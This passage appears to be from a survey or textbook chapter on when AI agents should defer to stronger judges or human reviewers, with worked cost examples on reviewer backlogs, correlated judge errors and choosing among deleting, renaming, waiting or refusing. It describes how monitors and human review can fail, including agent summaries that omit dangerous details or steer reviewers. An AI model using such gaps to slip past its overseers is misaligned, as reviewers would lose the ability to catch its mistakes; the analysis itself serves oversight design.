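If the penalty is 100 for an error and 2 for asking for help, asking is worthwhile only when it lowers the chance of error by more than 2 percentage points. Suppose a small judge is wrong on 30% of both maths and law questions, and a stronger judge is wrong on 5% of the maths questions but 29% of the law questions. Deferring to the stronger judge is then worthwhile for maths but not for law, even if the small judge is equally confident about both.

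Confidence-based deferral uses only the agent's side of this comparison. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show that it can fail when the stronger model is good at only some inputs, when labels are noisy, or when the data shift. The averaging probe is an example of failure under shift, because its confident scores would keep long attacks from reaching a language model. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train a separate deferral rule on examples of when the stronger model helps, but this rule also needs examples that resemble the new data.

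The stronger judge may also make the same mistakes as the weaker one. Saeed and colleagues cite a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that small decision models and larger AI judges tend to err on the same items. Suppose a small judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, and the system defers 200 cases, including 80 of those mistakes. The stronger judge is wrong on 5% of all cases. If its errors are independent of the small judge's, it gets 10 of the 200 wrong, and the system makes 30 errors, including the 20 it did not defer. If the stronger judge's errors are instead spread evenly over the cases the small judge gets wrong, and occur nowhere else, it gets 40 of the 80 wrong, and the system makes 60 errors. The stronger judge's overall accuracy is 95% in both scenarios, so a developer has to measure its accuracy on the deferred cases.

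People may make fewer of the same mistakes as a model, but they can be wrong in other ways. An agent's summary may omit the detail that makes an action dangerous, and its list of options may lead a reviewer to overlook a better option that isn't listed. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is on the list.

### When requests outnumber reviewers

Distribution shift tends to increase an agent's requests for help just when reviewers have the least experience with the cases. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and asks for help on about 50 of them, and its reviewers can check 60 a day. After a shift, it asks about 120 times a day. The backlog grows by 60 requests a day, so after five days a new request waits another five days for an answer. If an error has a loss of 100 and each day of delay adds 1 to the loss from asking, that loss rises from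 2 to 7. By Chow's rule, the agent should then act alone whenever the chance of error is below 7%.

The reviewers could instead spend four minutes on each request, or check only the half that seem riskiest. Suppose 24 of the day's 120 proposed actions are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 95% of the mistakes they see, and rushed ones catch 70%.

| How reviewers spend the day | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed |
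|---|---|---|
| All 120 requests, rushed | 16.8 | 7.2 |
| Riskiest 60, carefully, if they contain 18 mistakes | 17.1 | 6.9 |
| Riskiest 60, carefully, if they contain 12 mistakes | 11.4 | 12.6 |

If the verifier's ranking is good, careful review of half the requests works about as well as rushed review of all of them. If the shift has made the ranking no better than chance, as in the last row, careful review of half misses almost twice as many mistakes. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on randomly chosen requests to check whether the ranking still works.

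Even with a good ranking by chance of error, setting priorities also requires knowing the size of the possible loss and how long each review takes. If reviewing a payment takes 5 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 10, it saves 2 per minute. A contract that takes 15 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 15 saves 1 per minute, so the payment should come first.

Some systems limit requests in advance. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, but stays within a budget for human intervention. A fixed budget limits the reviewers' workload, but after a shift it leaves the robot to handle more of the difficult cases alone. Giving the agent less work avoids this. At 500 tasks a day, the agent in the example would send 60 requests, which the reviewers could handle.

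### Waiting, reversible steps and refusal

If nobody can answer at once, the agent can wait, take a reversible step, or refuse the task. Suppose the coding assistant could rename the table instead of deleting it, so a colleague can restore it if something breaks. A wrong deletion still costs 100. Renaming costs 3, and someone notices 80% of wrong choices in time to restore the table. Waiting costs 7, including the review. Refusing costs 20 if the deletion would have been right, because the work remains undone. The table below shows the average cost of each choice.

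| Chance that the deletion is wrong | Delete | Rename | Wait | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3.4 | 7 | 19.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 40% | 40 | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| 80% | 80 | 19 | 7 | 4 |

Each option has the lowest loss in one row. The right choice also depends on the agent's circumstances. For example, a car cannot safely wait in the fast lane of a motorway, and nobody can take back an email once its recipient has read it.

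The reason for stopping matters too. Liu and colleagues describe a checkpoint, proposed by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, that blocks an action if the request is unclear or if the agent has not verified the facts or lacks the authority to act. The system then asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands the case over. A limited check might have been enough for the flight, because the agent could have kept the original booking if it had looked for a suitable replacement first.

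*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can only act or refuse. Refusing always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from it. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. The paper's algorithm therefore acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows harm.

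An agent that refuses every unfamiliar task never finds out which ones it could have handled, because refusing does not reveal how well acting would have gone. If all the situations it meets are very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee good results, because the agent cannot try anything safely. Only outside information, such as a person's answer, can then show whether it needed to refuse.

A wrong estimate of the chance of error matters more for some options than others. If the assistant puts the chance at 2% when it is really 10%, it underestimates the expected loss from deleting the table by 8 and from renaming it by only 1.6, while the expected loss from waiting doesn't change. In a new environment, where the estimate is least reliable, this favours renaming the table, even though deleting it has a slightly lower expected loss at 2%.
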